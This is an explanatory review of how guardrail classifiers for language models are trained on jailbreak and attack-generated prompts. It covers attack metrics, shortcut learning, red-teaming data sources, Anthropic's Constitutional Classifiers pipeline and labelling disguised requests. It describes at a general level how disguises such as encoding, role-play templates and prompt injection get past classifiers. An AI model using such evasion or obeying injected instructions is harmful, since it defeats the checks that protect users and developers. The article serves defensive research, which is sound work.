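# Training Safety Classifiers on Attack-Generated Prompts

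## What guardrail classifiers do and where ordinary training data fails them

A guardrail classifier is a model that decides whether to block a request to a language model or the answer that comes back. It can be a separate program or a small component attached to the language model. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba publish such classifiers for others to use, and Anthropic has built its own for its Claude models. These classifiers exist because people keep finding ways to get language models to answer requests that developers trained them to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model's safeguards should prevent.

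Developers train guardrail classifiers on labelled examples, and many now include jailbreaks written by people or by language models. They hope that a classifier trained on enough attacks will also stop attacks nobody has collected yet, and the central question about the practice is how far that hope is justified.

### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a user types a chemistry question into a chatbot. An input classifier reads the question before it reaches the main model (the language model that will write the answer). The classifier reads only the user's prompt and returns a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the prompt is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer set in advance, the system sends back a stock refusal and the main model never starts. If the score is below the threshold, the prompt goes through to the main model.

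The main model then begins to write, and an output classifier reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which the output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score is a prediction about the whole answer, based on the part written so far. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence; otherwise, the user gets the full answer. The prompt therefore passes through the input classifier to the main model, and the model's answer passes through the output classifier to the user. Either classifier can trigger a refusal.

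The two classifiers cover different weaknesses. A disguised prompt may fool the input classifier, but the main model often replies in ordinary language, which the output classifier can judge. An attacker can get around this by asking for the answer in a private code, so Sharma and colleagues train the input classifier to catch such requests. Some systems instead use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. The newer Anthropic design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a check that uses little compute on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

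A guardrail classifier controls what goes into and out of the main model without changing it, whereas refusal training changes the main model's own parameters so that it declines harmful requests by itself. Developers usually use both. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding a guardrail is practical because further training of the main model is expensive and can make it less capable, while a guardrail can be a much smaller model that runs alongside it.

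Anthropic's company post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no classifiers blocked 14% of them. With input and output classifiers added, the system refused over 95%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more compute. Anthropic created both the defence and the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap in refusal rates is very large.

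### What the rates count

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one method of disguise, such as encoding the text, role play, or gradual escalation over several turns. The seed request is the plain request under the disguise. A variant is a modified form of a family that the classifier has already seen, such as a familiar role play with a different character. Variants need to be distinguished from new families because a classifier could stop every variant of the old families and still miss a new family completely.

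The worst case for a developer is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a dangerous technical project needs many correct answers, and a jailbreak that extracts only one gives an amateur little help.

The table below has invented counts for a system with an input classifier and no output classifier.

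| Requests | Sent | Flagged by the classifier | Let through | Harmful answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| The same 100 requests, disguised | 100 | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 |

Unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, is 90% for plain requests and 40% for disguised ones. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,200 verdicts that are right, is 92.5%, which is high even though the classifier missed most of the disguised requests.

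Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, but researchers define that aim in two ways. For the disguised requests in the table, the rate is 15% if success means that a harmful answer reached the user and 60% if it means getting past the classifier. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails, counts an attack as successful only if both the guardrail and the main model fail, and uses "pass-guardrail rate" for the share of attacks that get past the guardrail. In one of its tests, Meta's small Prompt Guard classifier let through all 315 harmful prompts written in Bengali, but the main model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a guardrail as successful whenever the classifier passes a prompt that still has its harmful aim, regardless of how a main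 model would respond.

An attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, which is often another language model. It depends on the number of attempts too, since an attacker who can try many times and keep the best result will score higher than one who gets a single attempt. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the criterion used to count a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these, because the two rates measure different things.

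### Learning the wording

Training a classifier means giving it labelled examples and adjusting it until its scores match the labels. This reinforces any pattern that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If all the harmful examples ask outright for weapons or poisons, and the harmless ones ask for recipes and holiday plans, a list of alarming words separates them about as well as an understanding of what the person wants. Once the classifier can separate the examples by their wording, further training on the same data does little to teach it to recognise intent. Attackers can exploit this by rewording a harmful request without changing its aim.

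Yang and colleagues ran a small test of this before building their own guardrail, which updates itself when it encounters unfamiliar prompts. They took 100 unsafe prompts in ordinary English from Aegis, a public dataset, and disguised each in three ways, one from each of three broad classes of attack, to make 300 jailbreaks. LlamaGuard-8B, one of Meta's widely used guardrail classifiers, flagged 72% of the plain prompts. It flagged 50% of those wrapped in a template of instructions, 20% of those placed inside program code, and 12% of those that were encoded.

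The test used only 100 prompts per condition, so its percentages are rough. A result of 72 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 80%, and 12 out of 100 with a rate from about 7% to 20%. The drop from plain to encoded text is still far too big to be chance. The test tried only one attack from each class. It measured only unsafe recall and included no disguised harmless prompts. It also involved no main model, so it doesn't show how many of the missed prompts would have produced a harmful answer.

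It also leaves the cause open. LlamaGuard might rely on wording, or it might be unable to read encoded text. Better evidence comes from a different kind of guardrail called a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it fell sharply on other collections of harmful prompts, in one case from 99.4% to 0.5%. A method that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, which suggests that the probes could score well there by relying on wording alone.

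In a more telling experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, depending on the model and dataset. When the same harmless content was phrased differently, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how harmful questions in those datasets tend to be phrased. They also reacted to vocabulary: on a separate set of harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, such as a programmer's question about killing a process, false-positive rates ran from 40% to 80%. Because probes of this kind are much simpler than LlamaGuard, the result shows that the failure can happen and what it looks like, but not how bad it is in other classifiers.

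Output classifiers can also be misled by wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families and found that adding refusal language to a harmful answer could change the verdict from harmful to harmless, even though the harmful content was still there. The proposed explanation is that developers often build the training data from the answers of safety-trained models, so the classifier learns to associate refusal language with safety.

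Large published guardrails show big drops in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, but some of the drop can come from a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, and LlamaGuard-3-8B from 51.1% to 24.8%. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. This difference lowers LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy on the new set because it correctly passes 97.3% of harmless prompts but catches only 21.8% of harmful ones. Its recall on harmful prompts, calculated from the published figures, was roughly 22% on the public set and 19% on the new one, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B's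 recall fell from about 90% to 30%, so it did get much worse at catching harmful prompts. Young does not settle on a cause, which could be test prompts that leaked into the training data or simply a new style of prompt. Some of the new prompts are also close to ordinary professional questions, and it is debatable whether a guardrail should block them.

Studies conflict on how much wording alone affects current guardrails. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that even a minor paraphrase of an answer that kept its meaning could flip a guard model's verdict. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tested guards for AI agents, found almost no such effect. Typos, changes of style and a human paraphrase in English moved the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond their normal noise, while translating the same instructions into other languages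 moved them more. The two studies tested different guards on different material, so both may be right. If the newer result holds up, modern guards are robust to rewording within ordinary English but weaken as the text moves further from it. The LlamaGuard results fit that pattern, since the English template hurt performance least and the encoding hurt it most, but three attacks are too few to establish a trend.

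### Intent or disguise

The obvious remedy is to add disguised requests to the training data. Attack-generated data consists of examples made by applying jailbreak methods to seed requests, by hand or by machine. It clearly gives the classifier something that plain requests don't, and there are two accounts of what that is.

On the first account, the classifier learns to recognise harmful intent. Training shows it the same aim under many disguises, so the disguises stop helping it predict the label and it relies on the aim instead. Qi and colleagues design their training around this idea, disguising harmless prompts as well as harmful ones so that a strange format alone does not predict the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does something similar with vocabulary, pairing each category of harmful prompt with harmless prompts on the same topic and in much the same words.

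On the second account, the classifier learns what particular disguises look like, so it now reacts to certain templates and encodings as well as to alarming words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in language models further trained to resist prompt attacks. These were main models rather than separate classifiers, but the training pressure is much the same.

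The two accounts predict the same results for attacks the classifier has seen and for close variants of them. They predict different results for a held-out family, which is an attack family kept out of training for testing. Suppose the invented classifier from the table, which flagged 40% of disguised requests, flags 95% after retraining on that disguise. Suppose it also flagged 40% of requests in a second, unrelated disguise before retraining. If it has learned to recognize intent, recall on the second disguise should also rise towards 95%, and harmless requests in the first disguise should pass. If it has learned to recognize the disguise instead, recall on the second should stay near 40%, and it should start blocking harmless requests in the first.

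Some existing results look like the second pattern. Wang and colleagues found in *SoK* that Prompt Guard let through none of 1,000 human-written jailbreaks gathered from the internet, and none of the variants that a program had made by mutating human-written templates. But it let through 94% of the prompts that a language model had composed and refined through trial and error. We would expect this result from a classifier that recognizes only certain disguises, but it isn't proof, because the comparison doesn't control for what Meta put into the training data.

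Recall on a held-out attack family can overstate or understate how well a classifier recognises harmful intent. A classifier might have learned to treat anything odd as harmful, so that it catches new disguises but also blocks harmless users who paste in code or write in an unusual language. Its high recall would look like an understanding of intent, and only its false-positive rate on unusual harmless traffic would show otherwise. Low recall can also mislead, because a classifier that recognises intent well in text it can read will still miss it in a new cipher it can't decode.

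## Collecting and generating attack prompts

A safety classifier can only train on attack prompts that someone has collected or written. Developers get these prompts from people they pay or invite to attack a model, from jailbreaks that appear in public or in chatbot logs, and from language models prompted to write new ones. A single training set can combine all three sources.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Diversity | Legal and privacy limits |
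|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid or volunteer attackers | Highest per attack, and it rises as the classifier improves | Real human effort, aimed at whatever the rules reward | Tends to narrow once attackers find a weak spot | Attackers can consent, but developers may have to withhold the most dangerous questions |
| Jailbreaks found in public or in logs | Cheap to collect, slow to sort | Highest, since users wrote them for their own purposes | Wide, but tilted towards popular attacks | Logs contain personal information |
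| Attacks written by language models | Lowest per attack | Hard to judge | Many prompts, often from a short list of methods | Needs a model that will write harmful text |

### Paying people to attack

Researchers were retraining classifiers on human attacks before chatbot jailbreaks became common. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to detect offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They collected 1,000 of these, retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to attack the new version. Three rounds produced 3,000 attacks. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

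The classifier became harder to fool. Workers could score up to five points in a session, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. The attackers had moved to negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows the background. Ordinary data gives a classifier that relies on alarming words few examples like these to learn from.

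The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

| Training data | Attacks from all three rounds | Ordinary offensive messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| With 3,000 ordinary offensive messages added | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| With 3,000 attacks added | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

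The zero is by design because workers could submit only messages that the original classifier passed. Training on attacks beat training on ordinary messages by about 26 points on attacks collected in the same way. It did worse on the other two test sets, and the published precision and recall show why. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. I calculate from these figures that the share of harmless comments flagged rose from roughly 1.5% to roughly 3.5%.

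The classifier had become more likely to flag messages in general. One likely reason is that the harmless messages added alongside the attacks were all friendly small talk, so few harmless examples resembled the attacks in style.

Dinan and colleagues then had workers attack the third-round classifier again, this time by writing replies within a conversation. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 back to 2.89, so the classifier lost some of the protection it had gained from three rounds of attacks. It had trained only on single messages, and workers could now suggest something offensive by playing on what the other speaker had said.

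Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, aimed for a much lower failure rate. At Redwood Research, they built a system in which one model continues a story by a sentence and a classifier blocks any continuation that injures a character. Injuries in fan fiction were a safe stand-in for failures that would be catastrophic in real life. They began with 166,210 labelled story snippets and added three kinds of attack data:

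- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 paraphrases of those snippets by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model
- 4,904 snippets that contractors wrote with a tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements

Each time they added attacks they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so a larger training set could not explain any gain.

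After all three rounds, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. Performance on ordinary stories did not change, but the test could hardly have detected a change because every version of the classifier, including the one with no attack training, missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets. Every version also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. A story generator can produce another continuation when one is rejected, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless.

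Training on the handwritten attacks and their paraphrases also made the tool-assisted attacks slower to find, so there was some transfer between attack methods. But the testers were contractors using the same tool that had produced much of the training data, and they tended to find borderline cases, such as a story implying that a character had died earlier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using the same tool with different tactics, they found more blatant failures with direct injuries. The doubled search time therefore applies to one group of attackers, and a different group could still find worse failures.

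Unlike the two studies above, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned its writers to attack a model or write normally, though it studied reading comprehension rather than safety. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model to fool. Everyone got the same base pay, and the first two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

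Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other test sets that people had written to fool models. On three such sets, RoBERTa scored about 6 to 10 percentage points higher than it did after training on ordinary questions. The researchers also tested on 12 outside datasets covering subjects such as biomedicine and news. BERT did significantly better on nine of these after training on ordinary questions, and by more than 10 points on six of them. Adversarial questions often helped on the DROP dataset, but it was also built adversarially.

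Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the 1,130 questions in an ordinary test set. The likely reason is that BERT was good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them and wrote more questions that needed arithmetic. Attackers who are paid for success have a reason to keep exploiting a weakness once they find it, which gives the developer plenty of data about that weakness but little about others.

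The study also found that models trained on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions usually did better than models trained only on the questions that had fooled a model, so discarding the failed attempts usually made the data worse. The disadvantage on outside datasets shrank when the researchers added adversarial questions to the original training data instead of using them alone. These results favour adding attacks to a broad training set and keeping the failed ones, provided their labels are right.

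All three studies found gains on attacks collected in a similar way to the training data, and none found a general gain on ordinary data. I would not conclude much more from them, because they used small models by current standards and none studied jailbreaks.

 

Human attacks are also expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months to collect more than 150,000 questions, about 33 cents each, but their writers were attacking weak models. Ziegler and colleagues measured 26 minutes per successful attack. At that rate, 1,000 successful attacks would take about 430 hours, not including time to check the labels. The cost rises as the classifier improves, because each successful attack takes longer to find.

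Jailbreaks against a modern guarded system cost even more. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 through a bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, or about $840 and 42 hours per report. Anthropic's company post describes a later public demonstration in which 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on attacks. Four winners shared $55,000, and the other participants were unpaid. Anthropic ran both exercises as tests, so the figures indicate the price of skilled attackers rather than of a training set.

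Developers also have to limit what they ask outside attackers to attempt. The bounty programme used ten target questions chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous. This precaution is sensible, but it means the attackers practise on milder questions than the ones the classifier most needs to block.

### Finding jailbreaks that already exist

People share jailbreaks on forums, researchers publish them in papers, and chatbot logs record attempts by ordinary users. These attacks are more realistic than commissioned ones because the people who wrote them wanted something from the model and weren't just earning points. The sample is biased, though. Forums favour prompts that are easy to copy, and a company's logs cover only attacks on its own product. Skilled attackers also have good reason to keep methods that work private.

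The best-known attempt to build training data from logs is WildTeaming, which researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. They used a language model to identify the tactics in jailbreaks that users had typed into chatbots, such as setting a request in fiction, and grouped similar tactics into about 5,700 clusters. A language model then applied several tactics at once to a plain harmful request, which produced combinations that users may not have tried. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, including plain and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless.

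The same institute used this method to make training prompts for its own guardrail, WildGuard. PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail from 2025, trained partly on translations of WildGuard's data. The training data for much later classifiers can therefore include tactics that users tried on chatbots in 2023 and 2024, translated into other languages.

Extracting tactics from a log yields more attacks than copying whole prompts, because one tactic can disguise any number of requests. But the tactics are still limited to what users had already tried. DARWIN, a system by Qi and colleagues, collects attack strategies from public platforms and then creates new ones by combining and altering them, which largely removes the distinction between found and machine-written attacks. It discards any candidate that closely resembles a strategy already in the pool and keeps the rest only if they succeed often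 enough against a safety-trained model in a closed test.

Logs raise a privacy problem that forum posts mostly don't. People tell chatbots about their health, jobs and families, and data-protection law in places such as the European Union restricts how a company can reuse that information. Extracting tactics reduces the exposure, since a tactic can be recorded without the personal details around it, but a person or a program still has to read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues kept user conversations out of the harmless part of their training data and paid contractors to write that part instead.

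### Generating attacks from a written policy

Anthropic's pipeline for its Constitutional Classifiers starts with a constitution rather than with attackers or logs. The constitution is a list, in ordinary English, of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In an example from Anthropic's company post, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.

The version for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, or with evading the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer and covers school chemistry, cleaning products, baking and many topics unrelated to chemistry. It also includes some plainly harmful requests, such as phishing, because this classifier is meant to block only help with chemical weapons.

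Sharma and colleagues turn the constitution into training data in five steps:

1. **Requests.** A "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes requests across all the prohibited and permitted categories.
2. **Answers.** The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. **Removing refusals.** Another prompted model filters out accidental refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. A refusal filed among the harmful answers would give the output classifier a wrong label to learn from.
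4. **Augmentation.** Programs and language models translate the text, paraphrase it, vary the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and apply known jailbreak techniques. They also combine these changes.
5. **Automated red teaming.** A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks on the prohibited requests.

The first four steps can produce labels with almost no extra work, because each request comes from a known category and is assumed to keep its meaning when translated or disguised. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the list and generate the data again without hiring attackers for the new subject. The main restriction is access to a helpful-only model. Anthropic has one, but outside researchers may have to use models that refuse part of the work.

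Automated red teaming needs more supervision than the other steps. The attacking model outlines a conversation in stages, then fills in each stage, so it can produce long, multi-turn attacks. Other models check whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks go into a pool that supplies the attacking model with examples for its next batch.

Many of these successes were of little use because the target had often produced something harmful that did not answer the original question. Adding those attacks to the training data made the classifiers worse, and training on every attack that passed the basic success test made them refuse too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the undisguised question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They also added a similar number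 of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and these harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This can be reconciled with the finding by Kaushik and colleagues that failed attempts are worth keeping, if the value of a failed attempt depends on whether its label is still correct. A question that BERT answered correctly was still valid and had a correct answer, but an attack that has drifted away from its harmful request may no longer be harmful, which would make its label wrong. Neither study tested attacks that keep their harmful aim but fail to fool the classifier, and those could well be useful.

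### What the ablations measure

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations on their training data, removing one part at a time to find out how much it contributed. They scored the classifier trained on each version by the share of attacks it caught at a fixed false positive rate.

The largest reported effect came from removing the harmless examples generated from the permitted list. This reduced the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the fixed pool of harmless text stayed in the training data. Robustness probably fell because a classifier that has not learned where permitted chemistry ends gives high scores to innocent questions, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, which lets more attacks through. Removing any one of three groups of permitted topics (harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated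 to chemistry) also hurt the classifiers, especially the output classifier.

More training data and a wider range of augmentations also helped. The augmentation experiment comes closest to measuring what attack data contributes, but it groups translations and paraphrases with jailbreak techniques, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

No ablation isolates the effect of the automated red-teaming data either. Sharma and colleagues say the data improved the classifiers in their bug-bounty system but give no figure. They left it out of the later system because the harmless questions that came with it were too close to the prohibited categories and added noise. The later system refused over 95% of Anthropic's test jailbreaks, so a classifier can do well on that test without automated red teaming, although this system's augmented data still included known jailbreak techniques.

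A direct test of what each kind of attack data adds would train three classifiers on the same number of examples. The first would get plain requests with translations and paraphrases, the second would also get known jailbreak techniques, and the third would add prompts from automated red teaming to all of these. The test would compare them at the same false-positive rate, on attack families that none had seen. Sharma and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the case for attack data in their pipeline rests on the performance of the whole system.

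In their preliminary work, they fine-tuned the main model to stop responding harmfully to successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. This was refusal training, not training for a guardrail classifier, but the result is still a reason for caution because a large set of similar attacks would hide this sort of failure.

### Why a million prompts can hold few attacks

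Machine generation makes it easy to build very large datasets. A developer with 500 seed requests, 20 disguises and 10 languages can produce 100,000 prompts by applying every disguise to every request in every language. Wording each prompt five ways would bring the total to 500,000. The dataset would still contain only 20 disguises, and the number of attack families may be smaller, because several of the disguises could be versions of role play.

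Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem when they interview many people from the same few households. Their answers overlap, so 100 interviews from ten households say less about a city than 100 from separate ones. The usual correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the total number of prompts, and m is the number that share each disguise. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results are for two prompts with the same disguise. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts as separate evidence. If ρ is 1, the classifier catches either all the prompts in a disguise or none of them, so the effective number of prompts is the number of disguises.

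The table uses an invented correlation of 0.1, which is fairly low, and treats the disguises as unrelated to each other.

| Seed requests | Disguises | Languages | Prompts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200,000 | about 200 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 200,000 | about 200 |
| 500 | 40 | 10 | 200,000 | about 400 |

Doubling the number of seed requests, languages or disguises adds 100,000 prompts, but only doubling the disguises doubles the evidence about disguises. The other two add almost none. The effective number of prompts can't exceed the number of disguises divided by ρ, however many prompts the developer generates. In the first row, that limit is 20 / 0.1, or 200.

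The formula strictly applies to a test set, where it measures how precisely the results estimate average recall across disguises. For training data, it is only an analogy. Extra seed requests and languages still help because a classifier needs to recognize many harmful topics and handle more than English, but they don't train it to recognize disguises missing from its training data.

Combining disguises makes the totals larger still. Qi and colleagues point out that 200 strategies applied in up to three steps allow roughly 200 × 200 × 200, or 8 million, sequences. Many of these differ only in order, and ignoring order and repetition leaves about 1.3 million combinations of three. Combinations can matter, because two familiar disguises may be hard to read when one is nested inside the other. But none of the sequences will include an attack family that is missing from the original 200 strategies.

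The paraphrases in the injury study show that row counts can overstate the number of new attacks. GPT-3 turned 1,492 handwritten snippets into 12,514 more, about eight times as many. Human labellers judged only 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious, compared with 46% of the handwritten snippets. The paraphrases therefore added about 2,600 injurious examples to the original 700 or so, a little under four times as many. Ziegler and colleagues had kept only paraphrases that the classifier passed as safe, which probably favoured those that had lost the injury. Those snippets may still have been useful as harmless examples.

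A more useful description of a dataset would start with the number of attack families and the share of prompts in each. One way ecologists measure diversity is to square each share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Twenty equally common families score 20. If role play makes up 81% of the prompts and the other 19 families have 1% each, the score is only about 1.5. Developers could also report how many separate people, forums or generating models the attacks came from, since 50,000 prompts from one model are likely to repeat the same patterns.

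Deciding what counts as a separate family is harder. Software that compares whole prompts for similarity can count one template as two different attacks when it is applied to poisons and to burglary, because the subjects differ. DARWIN partly avoids this problem by comparing strategies instead of finished prompts, but two strategies with different descriptions may still exploit the same weakness.

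Another option is to group disguises by their effect on a classifier. If training on one disguise also protects against a second, the two can count as one family for that classifier, however different they look to a person. But a developer could then relabel any new disguise the classifier caught as a variant of an old one, which would make transfer between families impossible by definition. Developers therefore have to settle the grouping before anyone tests the classifier on attacks it hasn't seen.

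## Labelling disguised requests, harmful and harmless

A program can easily wrap a request in a jailbreak template, but the result still needs a label before a classifier can learn from it. For example, a user might ask how to recover their own email password using a role-play template, copied from a forum, that tells the chatbot its rules no longer apply. The question is harmless but the template is a known jailbreak, so the right label depends on what the developer wants the classifier to detect.

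### Harm or manipulation

Many developers want a guardrail to detect harmful content, however the user presents it. For example, the classifier in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) should flag a prompt that falls into one of 13 categories of harm, and a strange format should not count against the prompt. Other developers want to detect manipulation, meaning any attempt to override a model's instructions. Their classifiers usually target prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

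| Kind of prompt | Example | Harm classifier | Manipulation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | How to get into an ex-partner's email account | Block | Allow |
| Disguised harmful | The same question inside the role-play template | Block | Block |
| Plain harmless | How to recover your own email account | Allow | Allow |
| Disguised harmless | The recovery question inside the same template | Allow | Block |

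A manipulation classifier lets through the plain question about the ex-partner's account, so the main model has to refuse it without help. It also blocks the user who forgot their password, who then gets no answer to a harmless question. That block is correct under the classifier's own labels, so it isn't counted in the false-positive rate.

Detecting manipulation makes sense in some settings. An AI agent that reads web pages shouldn't follow even harmless instructions from a stranger's page. A developer may also have to block a disguise because no later check can detect what it hides, as with the private codes that Sharma and colleagues train their input classifier to catch.

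A classifier can score poorly on a test that measures something it wasn't built to detect. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) ran Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier, on two collections of injection attacks. It caught only 28.3% of the attacks, though it passed 95.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Many injections ask for nothing that Llama Guard's policy prohibits, which probably explains much of the low score.

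*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reports a safety verdict and, under separate labels, the type of attack, such as a jailbreak attempt or an obfuscated attack. A developer could block prompts based on the safety verdict and only log the attack type. The instructions that Qi and colleagues give to their classifier, DARWIN-Guard, instead list "Jailbreak" as a category of unsafe content, next to violence and self-harm. Under that wording, a harmless question in a jailbreak template could count as safe or unsafe. In the training data, each disguised prompt keeps the label of the request inside it, so the harmless question is labelled safe.

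### When disguised harmless prompts are missing

A developer training a harm classifier needs examples of all four kinds in the table. Disguised harmless prompts are the easiest to leave out. People rarely use an attack to ask for something harmless, such as help recovering their own password, so a collection of real attacks will contain few of these prompts, and someone has to create them deliberately.

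If the developer leaves out harmless disguised requests, every disguised prompt in the training data is harmful, and a classifier can label them all correctly just by flagging the disguise. A test set split off from the same data also lacks harmless disguised requests, so it won't expose the shortcut.

WildJailbreak, the dataset built from tactics in chatbot logs, avoids the gap. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that it has 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. About 51% of the disguised prompts are harmful, so knowing that a prompt is disguised barely helps predict its label. The synthetic part of WildGuard's training set is even more balanced, with 15,778 disguised harmful prompts and 15,750 disguised harmless ones.

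A classifier can still learn shortcuts from a training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If most of the harmful prompts used encoding and most of the harmless ones used role play, encoding would predict harm. The balance has to hold within each attack family, which is harder to arrange when some families are rare.

An experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They then sent it 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones that it had not seen in training.

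| Safety data in training | Disguised harmful prompts answered | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Disguised prompts only, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Leaving out the harmless prompts slightly reduced harmful answers but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions. The experiment trained a main model to refuse, so it is indirect evidence about guardrail classifiers, but the same shortcut is available to a classifier for the same reason.

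Rao and colleagues ran the same 2,250 prompts through guardrails around a weakly defended model. With WildGuard, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. With the stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard, it answered 12.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 16.0% of the harmless ones. WildGuard had an advantage, because the tool that disguised its training prompts also disguised the test prompts. When Rao and colleagues removed all the synthetic disguised prompts from WildGuard's training data, its F1 score on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. They removed harmful and harmless prompts together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

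### How labels go wrong

Developers usually label a disguised prompt by copying the label of its seed request. This fails when the disguised prompt no longer makes that request. For example, a language model told to turn a question about breaking into an account into a poem may write one about trust, which would still get the copied label "harmful".

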